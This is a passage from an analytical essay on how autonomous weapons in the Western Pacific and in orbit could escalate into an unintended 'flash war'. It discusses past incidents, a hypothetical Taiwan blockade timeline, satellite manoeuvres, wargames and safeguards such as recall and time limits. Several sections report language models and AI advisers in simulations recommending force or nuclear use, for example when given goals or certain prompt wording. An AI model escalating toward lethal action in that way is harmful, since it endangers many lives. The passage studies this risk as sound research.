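Some of the launchers being hunted may also carry nuclear weapons. Saalman (2019) notes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that countries in the region increasingly leave unclear whether a missile's payload is conventional or nuclear, as China does with its DF-ZF hypersonic glider. A drone sent after conventional missiles could therefore destroy part of China's nuclear force, which is Posen's mechanism without a person choosing the target.

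### Encounters so far

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders, slow drones that measure salinity and temperature, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship launched a small boat and took one. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) reports that the Bowditch's crew asked for the glider back by radio, and that the Chinese ship ignored the request and sailed off. China's defence ministry said that its sailors had found an "unidentified device" and wanted to protect passing ships, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016).

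Washington complained through diplomatic and military channels. Two days after the seizure, China said it would return the glider, and on 19 December a Chinese warship handed it to an American destroyer. The Pentagon (2016) called the seizure unlawful but took no further action except to hold more talks. The glider had just finished a pre-programmed route and could not resist, so people settled the matter over four days of argument.

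On 17 January 2026, a Chinese WZ-7 surveillance drone flew through Taiwanese airspace over Pratas, a remote island with a small garrison. Taiwan's definition of an enemy "first strike" has included such intrusions since 2022, according to ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, January 23, 2026* (2026), so the flight could have triggered a military response. Taiwan condemned it and raised the garrison's alert level. But the drone flew beyond the range of the island's air defences, so Taiwan's response is weak evidence of restraint. Such a definition is harmless while people apply it, but would be much less so if an air-defence system applied it automatically.

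In June, a drone boat owned by Seasats, a California company, approached a Chinese destroyer, which changed course and did not fire. No government seems to have sent the boat, a slow, 12-foot Lightfish that costs about $240,000. A month earlier, a Lightfish had met a Chinese corvette during what the company says was the first autonomous transit of the Taiwan Strait (Taipei Times, 2026). In *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat*, Altman and Rogoway (2026) say China has not fired on the company's boats in any of these encounters, but they think destroying drone boats that come too close to warships could become commonplace, partly because nobody is aboard.

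Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war* (2026) rightly notes that a warship's captain would probably assume a government had sent a company's camera boat. The company has a reason to seek more close approaches because the footage attracts investors, and Beijing has already warned that close approaches to its navy risk escalation. The essay probably exaggerates in suggesting that a single camera boat could start a war, but it would be hard to convince an admiral who had just lost a ship to a similar boat that the company only wanted footage.

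### A blockade of Taiwan, minute by minute

A blockade is a more likely setting for a flash war than an invasion, because it would put armed forces close together for weeks while everyone still hoped to avoid fighting. China already rehearses parts of a blockade. On 18 October 2026 Taiwan said it had driven off 16 Chinese coast guard, research and fishing vessels at several places at once, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it drove away 16 Chinese ships involved in ‘maritime harassment’* (2026). In December 2025 about 2,000 Chinese fishing boats lined up in formation in the East China Sea. One analyst told The New York Times that such boats are too small to enforce a blockade but could obstruct foreign warships.

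In a hypothetical scenario, China announces that its coast guard will inspect all ships bound for Taiwan, and Taiwan sends armed drones to escort a tanker.

| Time | What happens | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | China announces the inspections | All the governments, over several days |
| Day 5, 20:00 | Taiwan's drone boats and aircraft set out with the tanker, and Chinese jamming cuts their radio links | Taiwanese commanders, until the links fail |
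| 21:00:00 | A drone boat swerves around a fishing vessel and heads for a Chinese frigate 2 km away at 80 km/h | The frigate's captain, who has 90 seconds |
| 21:01:00 | The frigate's guns, in automatic mode, sink the boat | The captain, if he overrides the guns |
| 21:01:05 | Taiwanese drones 3 km away detect the gunfire and attack the frigate | Nobody in Taiwan |
| 21:02:00 | Two drones get through and kill 15 sailors | Nobody |
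| 21:10 | Software gives Chinese commanders a ranked list of drone launch sites on Taiwan's coast | The commanders, who must approve any strike |
| 21:30 | Beijing considers its response | Chinese leaders, for as long as they think they can afford to wait |

Taiwanese commanders lose control as soon as the jamming cuts the links, and once the frigate has fired, nobody on either side can call off the drones. Either of two simple rules could have prevented the deaths. The drones could have returned to base when they lost contact, or they could have had orders never to attack a crewed ship in response to the loss of an uncrewed boat. Under the second rule, Taiwan would have lost only one boat.

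The first rule would let China remove the tanker's escort just by jamming it, and the Belfer Center argues for autonomy because the weapons must keep working when jammed. The second rule would weaken the escort less, since the boats could still protect the tanker against Chinese drones, but a Chinese frigate could sink them one at a time without risk to its crew. Taiwan's government would have to decide before the crisis whether it preferred losing boats or risking an attack that nobody could call off.

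### How the Western Pacific compares with a land war

Jamming makes the pressure to delegate (step 1) stronger at sea. In Ukraine, many pilots work within a few tens of kilometres of their drones, and some steer them through fibre-optic cables that nobody can jam. Neither method works well across a strait full of enemy ships.

Step 2 is also worse, because there is no front line. Chinese, Taiwanese, American, Japanese and Philippine vessels already share the same waters with fishing fleets and private drones, so several states' machines can meet without anyone crossing a border. A weapon designed around one opponent may therefore run into another. *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Chinese forces were shadowing an American warship while Taiwan faced a Chinese vessel further north.

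The sea is mostly safer on step 3. After a clash on the water, a cruise missile needs nine minutes to cross the strait and a drone needs longer, although the fastest missiles need little more than one minute. Fighting also spreads less easily, because a swarm far out at sea has few other forces within range to draw in.

At step 4, the Western Pacific is safer than a land front in some ways and more dangerous in others. Leaders have a reason for restraint when the ships hit are uncrewed, and there are few civilians at sea. But one hit on a warship can kill more people than the loss of many trenches. Leaders would also be reacting in peacetime, when their response could start a war between nuclear powers, whereas Russia and Ukraine were already at war when their drones met. In one respect, step 5 is worse than on most land borders, because the two governments whose machines are most likely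 to collide would have trouble calling each other. Washington and Beijing have hotlines, but China cut off most official exchanges with Taiwan in 2016.

### Satellites that approach each other

Armed forces have long sent satellites to look closely at other satellites, which engineers call rendezvous and proximity operations. Repair, refuelling, inspection and sabotage all use the same skills, so observers can learn little about a satellite's purpose from watching it approach. In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way of others. This was useful, but a satellite that can do it could also tow away someone else's working satellite. In 2020 the head of the US Space Force said that two Russian satellites had been following an American spy satellite.

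Orbital mechanics adds to the ambiguity. If a satellite about 550 kilometres up speeds up or slows down by 1 metre per second, it drifts along its orbit about 17 kilometres further from its expected position with each orbit. A satellite that would have passed another at a distance of 50 kilometres can nearly hit it three orbits later, in less than five hours. In the first hour, a burn this small looks the same whether its purpose is routine maintenance, debris avoidance or attack.

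Limited contact is a stronger reason than light delay to put decisions on board satellites. A ground station can contact a satellite in low orbit for ten minutes or less per pass, and without relay satellites or stations abroad, its operators may wait hours for the next one. Light delay, which writers on autonomy in space often mention, hardly matters in Earth orbit, since a radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel to a satellite 36,000 kilometres up and back. The round trip to the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, which would matter more in a fight there.

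Whether that wait matters depends on how fast the satellites approach each other. A satellite approaching another in a similar orbit might close at 5 metres per second and take nearly three hours to cover 50 kilometres. Satellites on crossing orbits can close at up to 15 kilometres per second and cover the same distance in about three seconds. People can supervise the slow approach if their communication links work, but the outcome of the fast one depends on what the owners decided hours earlier.

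### Dodging without coordination

A 2019 case shows how civilian satellite owners can end up moving satellites without talking to each other. In late August the European Space Agency (ESA) saw that its Aeolus wind-measuring satellite might hit Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first communications satellites. SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move. The estimated risk then rose to more than 1 in 1,000, over ten times the level at which ESA acts, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator from seeing the later messages. On 2 September ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters about half an orbit before the closest point, and the satellite passed safely above Starlink 44.

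The 2019 encounter between an ESA satellite and a SpaceX satellite ended well because ESA knew that SpaceX would not move its satellite. If both satellites had moved, each choosing at random whether to go up or down, there would have been a 50% chance that they moved the same way and gained little distance. Airliners avoid this problem because their collision warning systems agree by radio which aircraft climbs and which descends. Satellites from different owners had no such system in 2019, and ESA and SpaceX were communicating by email.

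In 2021 China told the United Nations that its crewed space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that in the second case the satellite was manoeuvring continuously, so Chinese controllers could not predict where it would go. The United States replied that the risk had not been high enough to require an emergency warning. Both statements may be true, because an operator that knows where its satellite will go sees less danger than one that has to guess.

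Automation has since taken over much of this work. Starlink satellites receive warnings of close approaches and decide on board how to avoid them. SpaceX reported about 144,000 such manoeuvres to American regulators for the six months to May 2025, roughly 800 a day. This is probably the largest body of evidence on machines avoiding each other, and it is fairly reassuring about step 2. Dodging tends to increase the distance between two craft, so they have less reason to dodge again. In the earlier model, this means the loop gain is usually well below 1.

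However, this evidence comes from cooperative owners. SpaceX publishes the predicted paths of its satellites, which a military would not want to do in a crisis. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive complained that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators. Software built to follow another satellite would also make each side react more strongly to the other's moves. If a western satellite moves off whenever an eastern inspector satellite comes within 50 kilometres, and the inspector always tries to stay within 30, they will chase each other until one runs short of fuel. Nothing explodes, but if the western satellite runs short first, its government loses it years early and may be tempted to give the next one a bodyguard satellite with orders to stop the inspector.

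### Interceptors in orbit

Weapons that shoot at missiles from space leave the least time to decide. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes, and satellites usually need most of the first minute to detect it and work out where it is heading.

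Suppose a space-based interceptor averages 4 kilometres per second and has 135 seconds to reach a missile. It can reach one up to 540 kilometres away. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the range falls to 420 kilometres, and if approval takes a minute, it falls to 300. Because the interceptors orbit the Earth, the owner needs enough of them for one always to be in range, and that number rises roughly with the inverse square of the range. A 30-second approval therefore requires about 65% more interceptors, and a one-minute approval more than triples the number. An owner who can't afford three times as many interceptors will want the software to fire without human approval.

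An automatic defence that fires only at missiles in flight is less worrying than a weapon that attacks on suspicion, because a false alarm caused by sunlight gives the interceptor nothing to hit. It could still hit the wrong rocket, such as a satellite launcher that the software misclassified as a missile. An interceptor that can reach a missile can often reach a low satellite too. A nuclear power that wanted to be sure it could retaliate would therefore have a reason to destroy such interceptors early in a crisis, and their owner could easily read that attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

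### Satellites that serve nuclear and conventional forces

That reading is plausible for other satellites too. The American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, and they helped warn American troops in Iraq before Iranian missiles hit their base in January 2020. AEHF, another small group of satellites, carries both the president's nuclear orders and messages for ordinary troops. GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

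An enemy fighting a conventional war has good military reasons to blind the satellites that warn of its missiles, which would set off the mechanism Posen described. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that attacks on warning and command systems could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Autonomous systems could make such an attack by accident. Jamming software told to find and block the enemy's most important signals might target the nuclear channel because it is the best protected.

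The victim would also have trouble finding out what had happened. A satellite can stop responding because of a jammer, a hacker, a solar storm, a piece of debris or a broken part, and nobody can quickly inspect it up close. Owners could put nuclear and conventional functions on separate satellites, as the United States has planned to do for its protected communications. Separation would help an enemy that wanted to avoid nuclear war spare the nuclear satellites, but it would also show an enemy preparing a nuclear strike which satellites to attack.

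Space is more dangerous than a land war at step 1 for interceptors, and at step 4 when a satellite has a nuclear role. A slow approach in a similar orbit is safer at step 3 than two swarms a kilometre apart, provided controllers keep in contact. Space is safer at step 4 when the loss is an ordinary satellite, since nobody dies and the public barely notices.

Step 5 has an advantage in orbit because damage there also harms the attacker. When China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile in 2007, it left more than 3,000 trackable pieces, and many of them stayed for years in the path of other satellites, including China's own. This gives governments a strong reason to avoid weapons that shatter their targets, but little reason to avoid jamming or hacking, which leave no debris and can take effect in seconds.

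## Would an exchange between machines become a war?

Boats in a strait or satellites in orbit could destroy each other within a minute, but their owners would not be at war until people ordered further attacks. Sceptics focus on that decision, which is step 4 of the argument. They expect leaders not to order more attacks, and the history of war gives this view considerable support.

### Leaders can refuse to answer

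A government that has just lost 40 uncrewed boats can protest, ask for compensation or do nothing. Horowitz points out that many warnings about AI and escalation assume leaders would give up control over events, which they normally guard. Trump used that control in 2019 when he called off the strikes on Iran.

Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, replies in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that leaders may not have time to use their right to refuse. Fighting at machine speed leaves little time to exchange messages or look for a way out. Machines could also undermine an attempt to stop the fighting. Suppose the western government orders its swarm to attack less often, as an offer to talk. If the eastern swarm is programmed to exploit every opening, it may respond to the slower pace by attacking harder.

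Laird's reply is strongest while the fighting continues. If two small swarms destroy each other far out at sea and nothing else is within range, the leaders have hours to think, so the sceptics' point holds.

Leaders may also not want to refuse. *Ghost in the Machine* uses the Greek historian Thucydides to argue that fear of losing status can be as strong as fear of physical harm. Before the Peloponnesian War, Sparta offered Athens peace terms several times. The Athenians rejected them because they feared losing power if they gave up the city of Potidaea or granted independence to the island of Aegina. A government whose expensive new fleet lost its first fight could feel the same fear even if no sailors died.

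### How rare pre-emptive and accidental wars are

A pre-emptive war begins when a state attacks because it believes the other side is about to, whereas in a preventive war a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. An article for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, reports that Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six Day War of 1967. According to the article, such wars are rare because governments can seldom be sure whether an opponent is preparing to attack or defend, so they hesitate. Accidental wars seem to be at least as rare. Reiter found almost no wars since 1945 that began through inadvertent escalation.

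This is the sceptics' best evidence, but it has weaknesses. One of the three wars was the First World War, so a rare type of war can still do enormous harm. The categories also overlap. Morgan and colleagues treat China's intervention in Korea as resulting from inadvertent escalation, while Reiter counts it as pre-emptive. A war can have several causes, and counting only the wars that fear of attack caused on its own leaves out those it helped to cause.

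Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on the theory of war, explains how an advantage in attacking first can contribute to war. In this theory, two governments avoid war when some settlement is better for both than fighting. The advantage of attacking first rarely outweighs the costs of war, so pre-emptive wars are rare, but even a small advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept.

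Suppose two governments dispute a strait that is worth 100 to each of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives them at least 30. The eastern share can be anywhere from 30 to 70. Now suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by *d* percentage points. Attacking is then worth 30 + *d*, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 40 to

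40 − 2*d*.

If *d* is 15, war is avoidable only if the eastern share is between 45 and 55, which leaves much less room for mistakes. If eastern leaders wrongly believe that their basic chance of winning is 65%, they think attacking first is worth 60 and reject every division the western government would accept. Without the first-strike advantage, they would have settled for 45, and the same mistake would have done no harm. Historians might blame such a war on overconfidence or a failed negotiation, and it would not appear in a count of pre-emptive wars. If autonomous swarms increase *d*, they could make war more likely even if pre-emptive wars remain as rare as Reiter found.

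The article's explanation for the rarity of pre-emption is also weaker after machines have fought. Leaders who see an enemy fleet gathering can tell themselves it may be an exercise. Once that fleet's drones have sunk several of their ships, they know they have been attacked, even if they doubt that the enemy intended it.

### Whether armed forces keep control of their weapons

Horowitz's main argument on this point is that armed forces want weapons that work, and a weapon that attacks the wrong target does not. Modern forces test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is one of the main obstacles to its adoption in the American military. Commanders also like to have control over their weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he planned for the new B-21 bomber to have a crew and liked having a "man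 in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Armed forces are sometimes too cautious. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready to use.

Horowitz also doubts that a rapid conventional defeat would panic a nuclear power, because governments already plan how they would respond to losing. He accepts that this argument is weaker where the same command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

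Horowitz's evidence is mostly about nuclear forces, which get far more care than a patrol boat does. He also treats the armed forces as the ones who decide whether to adopt AI, though he notes that political leaders may want to adopt it faster than their officers do. To show why officers might give way, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), in *The Machine Beneath*, ask readers to imagine generals telling Congress after a defeat that they had an AI system as good as the enemy's but had not finished testing it.

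Human control may also loosen when it matters most. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a US Army exercise set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had led to a cyber war against American military networks. Participants came from 14 technology companies and the US Cyber Command, and their work included a policy on when to let AI agents defend networks with less supervision. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that under heavy attack there might be "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". That is reasonable for defending a network, but it means a government's peacetime rules are a poor guide to how much control its officers would keep in a crisis.

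### Institutions and plans

Some sceptics think the flash war argument overstates the importance of technology. Horowitz cites Jon Lindsay and Joshua Rovner, who both study technology in war, on the gap between what people expect of a new technology and what organisations manage to do with it. The Replicator programme, which fell far short of its target, is an example. According to *Ghost in the Machine*, Lindsay thinks studies of future war usually put autonomous machines into familiar wars and neglect how human societies would behave in unfamiliar ones. On this view, orders, supply and habits of command will determine the pace of a war more than a drone's reaction time will.

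But institutions can also speed up a war, as Germany's mobilisation plan did in July 1914. Rules for autonomous weapons work the same way. Officials write them in peacetime, and in a crisis they take effect before leaders can reconsider. The sceptics are right that people set the pace, but a war could still escalate too quickly for leaders to stop it.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has argued from Cold War history that technology usually contributes to escalation rather than causing it by itself. Laird draws on her other work on conventional attacks that seem to threaten nuclear forces to argue that autonomous weapons would be dangerous. His example is set in the Baltic region around 2030, where Russia has invaded and NATO is trying to drive Russian troops out. NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland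 and Lithuania. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same air defence and command networks, so the attack could set off the escalation that Posen described.

Altmann and Sauer's mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides, but in this example Russia needs no swarms of its own, because one side's weapons alone can make the other fear for its nuclear forces. Laird expected Russia to respond to American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear and hypersonic missiles. He underestimated Russian interest in autonomy, as the Molniya drones show, but a weaker side's reliance on nuclear weapons remains a serious problem.

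A different sceptical argument comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) concludes that the usual fears about military AI rest on a mistaken view either of the technology or of how armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process for applying force. He rates the real risk as low. His view of the technology is out of date after eight years of progress, but his point about process is still valuable, because a weapon's effects depend on who plans the mission, what area it covers and who checks the result.

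However, Lewis's low estimate of risk does not cover flash war. He measures risk by civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, and he does not examine escalation between two states. The fears he does examine are that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis himself warns against risk assessments that miss major dangers. He recalls that BP told its employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before its Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

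### RAND's wargame

No real clash between autonomous forces has tested these arguments, so researchers have used wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict. In the best known, from the RAND study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong's team explored whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems.

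In the wargame that Wong describes in RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an exchange between machines did become a war. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong says her team had thought the robots might destroy each other and nobody would care, but people died, and "it was a different game after that". This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, in which only the teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. Whether a clash leads to war may depend less on how many machines it destroys than on whether it kills people.

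The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve. This is a form of brinkmanship, but a software setting is not visible to a rival the way a warship is. A government that switches its boats to full autonomy as a warning may take the extra risk without its rival noticing. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

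The game shows little more than a plausible route to unintended escalation, and RAND calls the study exploratory. People had to decide beforehand how the machines would behave, so the game could not show how real software from two countries would interact. A single game also cannot show what the same players would have done without the machines.

An older simulation suggests they might have escalated anyway. *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), a Pentagon document about a simulated war between China and an American-Japanese alliance, describes how each side misjudged the other. China deliberately avoided hitting American forces, not realising that the targets it had already attacked were enough to bring in the United States. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's red line. The account of these mistakes does not mention autonomous weapons.

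### Newer games with human players

In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran the games described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, acted for a country called Green in a dispute with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organisers told some players, chosen at random, how advanced Purple's AI was and left the others uncertain. In the opening crisis, players chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. More than 60% of each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and no player relied on military measures alone.

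CSIS is sceptical of flash war claims and rightly objects that researchers had hardly tested them. It also argues that because wars are rare, a system that has learned from past crises should treat extra surveillance flights as routine, which they usually are. This is sensible for a system that advises a government on whether war is coming, but it applies less to a drone that must decide whether an approaching object is a missile, because the drone is judging a single object and not the chance of a war.

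The experiment is also weak evidence against flash war. It varied what players knew about the enemy's AI but not how fast the fighting moved, and the organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so the players' actions could not set off a spiral. With about 15 players in each group, a comparison would usually detect only a very large difference, such as 25% of one group and 75% of another choosing the same option. CSIS itself concludes that not knowing an enemy's algorithms makes escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting.

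A larger experiment comes closer to step 4. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 experts in 48 teams to advise an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group. The teams first recommended rules for an AI system that linked the defences of all the group's ships. Whatever they recommended, the president switched it on, and three days later a destroyer using it killed many of the militia crews. The teams then advised on what to do next. In a randomly chosen half of the scenarios, China tried to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while in the others it protested, called for calm and pulled its boats back.

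China's behaviour changed the teams' advice, which supports the sceptics because the experts were responding to the rival's policy as well as to the shooting. But the teams represented the country whose weapon had made the mistake, while step 4 depends more on the victim, and nobody played the Chinese leaders. Lamparth and colleagues also do not report how many teams chose to attack, and their category of aggressive actions includes defending, deterring and gathering intelligence.

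Another result bears on Horowitz's claim that armed forces insist on reliable weapons. Some teams read that the system's threat assessments were 95–99% accurate in tests, while others read that they were 70–85% accurate. Neither this difference nor the quality of the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the orders the teams recommended. With about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, if the experts cared about reliability as much as Horowitz expects officers to, a weapon that is wrong about one threat in five should have visibly changed their recommendations.

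Some war games assume the danger exists and test remedies for it. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes one that CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran with experts around 2024. It was set in the South China Sea six years later, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. Participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vessels even if China ignored them, because American machines would then at least behave predictably.

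### What a wargame cannot show

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, distinguishes exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that organisers repeat often enough to draw conclusions. RAND's game was exploratory. Such games are good at revealing possibilities their designers had missed, such as players using autonomy settings as signals, but they can't show how often those possibilities would occur.

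League and Dawson (2026), two researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most war games also have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that players have a strong bias towards doing something. People who set aside a day to play out a crisis do not want to spend it waiting, whereas a real president may be glad when nothing happens. This bias would make games exaggerate escalation. On the other hand, players do not fear being blamed for a lost war, which may make them calmer than real leaders would be.

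Time is the hardest thing to reproduce in a game. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran with NATO defence attachés, AI played the opponent, which improves on a fixed script because the opponent can respond to the players. But the game represented about 24 hours in five turns, or nearly five hours a turn. The 34-second exchange in the earlier loop-gain example would fit inside a single turn, and an organiser would have to announce the result. Games with people can test how leaders respond after such an exchange (step 4), but they can hardly test whether it would happen (step 2).

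Simulations with AI players could run at machine speed and can be repeated hundreds of times. League and Dawson warn that repetition does not remove a bias that every run shares. In their games about Napoleon, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because it was repeating the historical record. The results also can't be checked against a real case, because two nuclear-armed powers have never fought a nuclear war.

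### When machines only advise

Software that never fires a weapon could also draw leaders into war. Price and colleagues imagined this in 2018 in the fictional war of May 2024 mentioned in the opening section. In their story, both governments rely on systems that analyse huge amounts of data and recommend what to do. China has linked its system directly to logistics, cyber, space and power systems, so the software can raise readiness by itself.

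| Time | What happens | What the other side's software concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat hits a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret weapons equipment aboard | – |
| 04:47 | Chinese supply, space and power systems are raising their readiness | China may be about to seize islands that American allies hold |
| 05:05 | American headquarters are discussing a response, so their communications traffic rises | Something is happening in the American command network |
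| 05:15 | The United States orders a show of force, as its software advised | An American attack is coming, and China should strike first |
| 05:20 | Chinese leaders approve missile and cyber strikes | The United States should use a few nuclear weapons to end the attack |
| 06:24 | The fighting has stopped, and millions are dead | – |

The story shows a feedback loop that includes human decisions. American officials stop to think and consult each other, as everyone would want, and the Chinese software counts the extra communications as a warning sign. Each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of a threat. A weapon that waits for confirmation would not interrupt this loop, because no weapon fires until the leaders approve the strikes.

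But the story depends on leaders who accept drastic advice very quickly. Chinese leaders approve an attack on the United States five minutes after an American show of force, and neither side calls the other. Price and colleagues concede that the war would probably not have happened if the software had recommended contacting the adversary. They argue that people would trust the software as they trust a map application, because it had nearly always been right. That explains why an officer might accept its account of where ships are, but it is a less convincing reason for a president to start a nuclear war. The officers of 1979 showed much more doubt when their screens showed a large missile attack.

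The evidence on whether AI advisers favour war is mixed. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI system each played the American National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The people kept raising the stakes to show China they were willing to confront it, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Payne found much more escalation, and League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of his simulations.

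League and Dawson's trials suggest a reason for the difference. In their first two games, AI players with no fixed goal avoided war over a border dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that three trials prove little. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, which may also explain the difference. Even so, the result should worry governments, since a military adviser will normally have such a goal.

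Lamparth and colleagues found that instructions could also have unexpected effects. When language models played their Taiwan game, some were given the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. These instructions made GPT-3.5 recommend firing at Chinese vessels more often. They did not have this effect on the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they did make those models less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. All three models are now obsolete, so the details may not apply to current ones. The problem that advice can change with the wording of a prompt is harder to dismiss, because nobody in a crisis would have time to ask the same question in many different ways.

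Advisory software could also influence leaders after a clash between machines. Suppose an eastern boat's software mistakes a western supply ship for a warship and sinks it. If the headquarters uses the same recognition software, the government will receive a summary that also describes the ship as a warship. The boat and the headquarters would appear to be two separate sources, but both would have made the same mistake. To remain able to refuse escalation, a government would need someone to examine the original images before reading the software's conclusion.

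### The weaker claim

The sceptics' arguments do serious damage to the idea that machines could start a war by themselves. They do much less damage to a weaker claim, that an exchange between machines makes a later human decision for war more likely. Let *w*₀ be the chance that a crisis leads to war if the machines never fight, *w*₁ the chance if they do, and *e* the chance that they fight. The overall chance of war is

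*w*₀ + *e* × (*w*₁ − *w*₀).

As an invented example, suppose the chance of war is 5% in a crisis without an exchange between machines (*w*₀) and 15% in a crisis with one (*w*₁). If one crisis in ten includes an exchange, the overall chance of war rises only from 5% to 6%. If half of all crises do, it doubles to 10%, even though leaders would still refuse to go to war after 17 out of 20 exchanges, as the sceptics expect.

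Nobody knows the real values. For a clash that destroys only drones in a quiet year, *w*₁ could be close to *w*₀, and it might even be lower if the clash frightened both governments into talking. Evidence from games and real incidents suggests that *w*₁ rises when people die and when the rival's other behaviour already looks hostile. Damage to anything a government needs for its nuclear forces would probably raise it most. These conditions are most likely in a crisis, when governments would also be most willing to let their weapons act alone, so *e* and *w*₁ would tend to rise together.

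## Circuit breakers, recall and limits on where autonomy is used

Step 5 of the argument is that no authority can halt both sides, and no available remedy would create one. But an exchange ends if one side's weapons stop on their own, if the two governments agreed beforehand when their weapons must stop, or if the weapons are too far apart to react to each other. Governments have tried all three, mostly with mines and warships.

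### Recall, time limits and geofences

The most direct safeguard is a recall order, a coded message that makes a weapon break off its attack. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American attack drone, can call off its dive until shortly before impact, and the Harop, a later relative of the Harpy, has a similar function. Jamming can block a recall order, and an enemy who learned the code could send one. The second risk is the usual explanation for why American nuclear missiles on alert, unlike test missiles, cannot be ordered to destroy themselves in flight.

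During the Cold War, the US Air Force used a procedure called "fail-safe" to guard against lost messages. Bombers launched on a warning flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a bomber with a broken radio would return home. Similarly, a drone's permission to attack could lapse unless its operator renewed it every minute. Jamming would then prevent the drone from attacking without supervision, but anyone with a jammer could disarm it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, most of today's drones crash or drift off course when they lose their link. This is a crude, unplanned fail-safe, and armies are working hard to eliminate it.

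Designers can program a weapon to respond to lost contact in stages. A drone boat, for example, could finish an attack that a person had already approved, hold its fire for an hour, then go home. An enemy would have to jam it for the whole hour to drive it away.

A time limit on a weapon works without a radio link. Mines laid in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking fishing boats and merchant ships after the war, and a Chinese delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that they had killed more than 500 people. The conference banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and anchored ones unless they became harmless as soon as they broke loose. In a current of two knots, a drifting mine that met this rule would travel less than four kilometres before becoming harmless. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel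 landmines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

Russia never joined the Hague convention on mines. In March 2022, the Turkish and Romanian navies destroyed mines that had drifted across the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for them.

Time limits would help most after the fighting stops. A seven-day limit would have prevented the sinking of the Chinese cruiser in Leys's ceasefire scenario. For the 50 faulty drones in the earlier example, a 20-minute limit would cut the number of wrong attacks from 300 to 100. Neither limit would affect an exchange that lasts only seconds.

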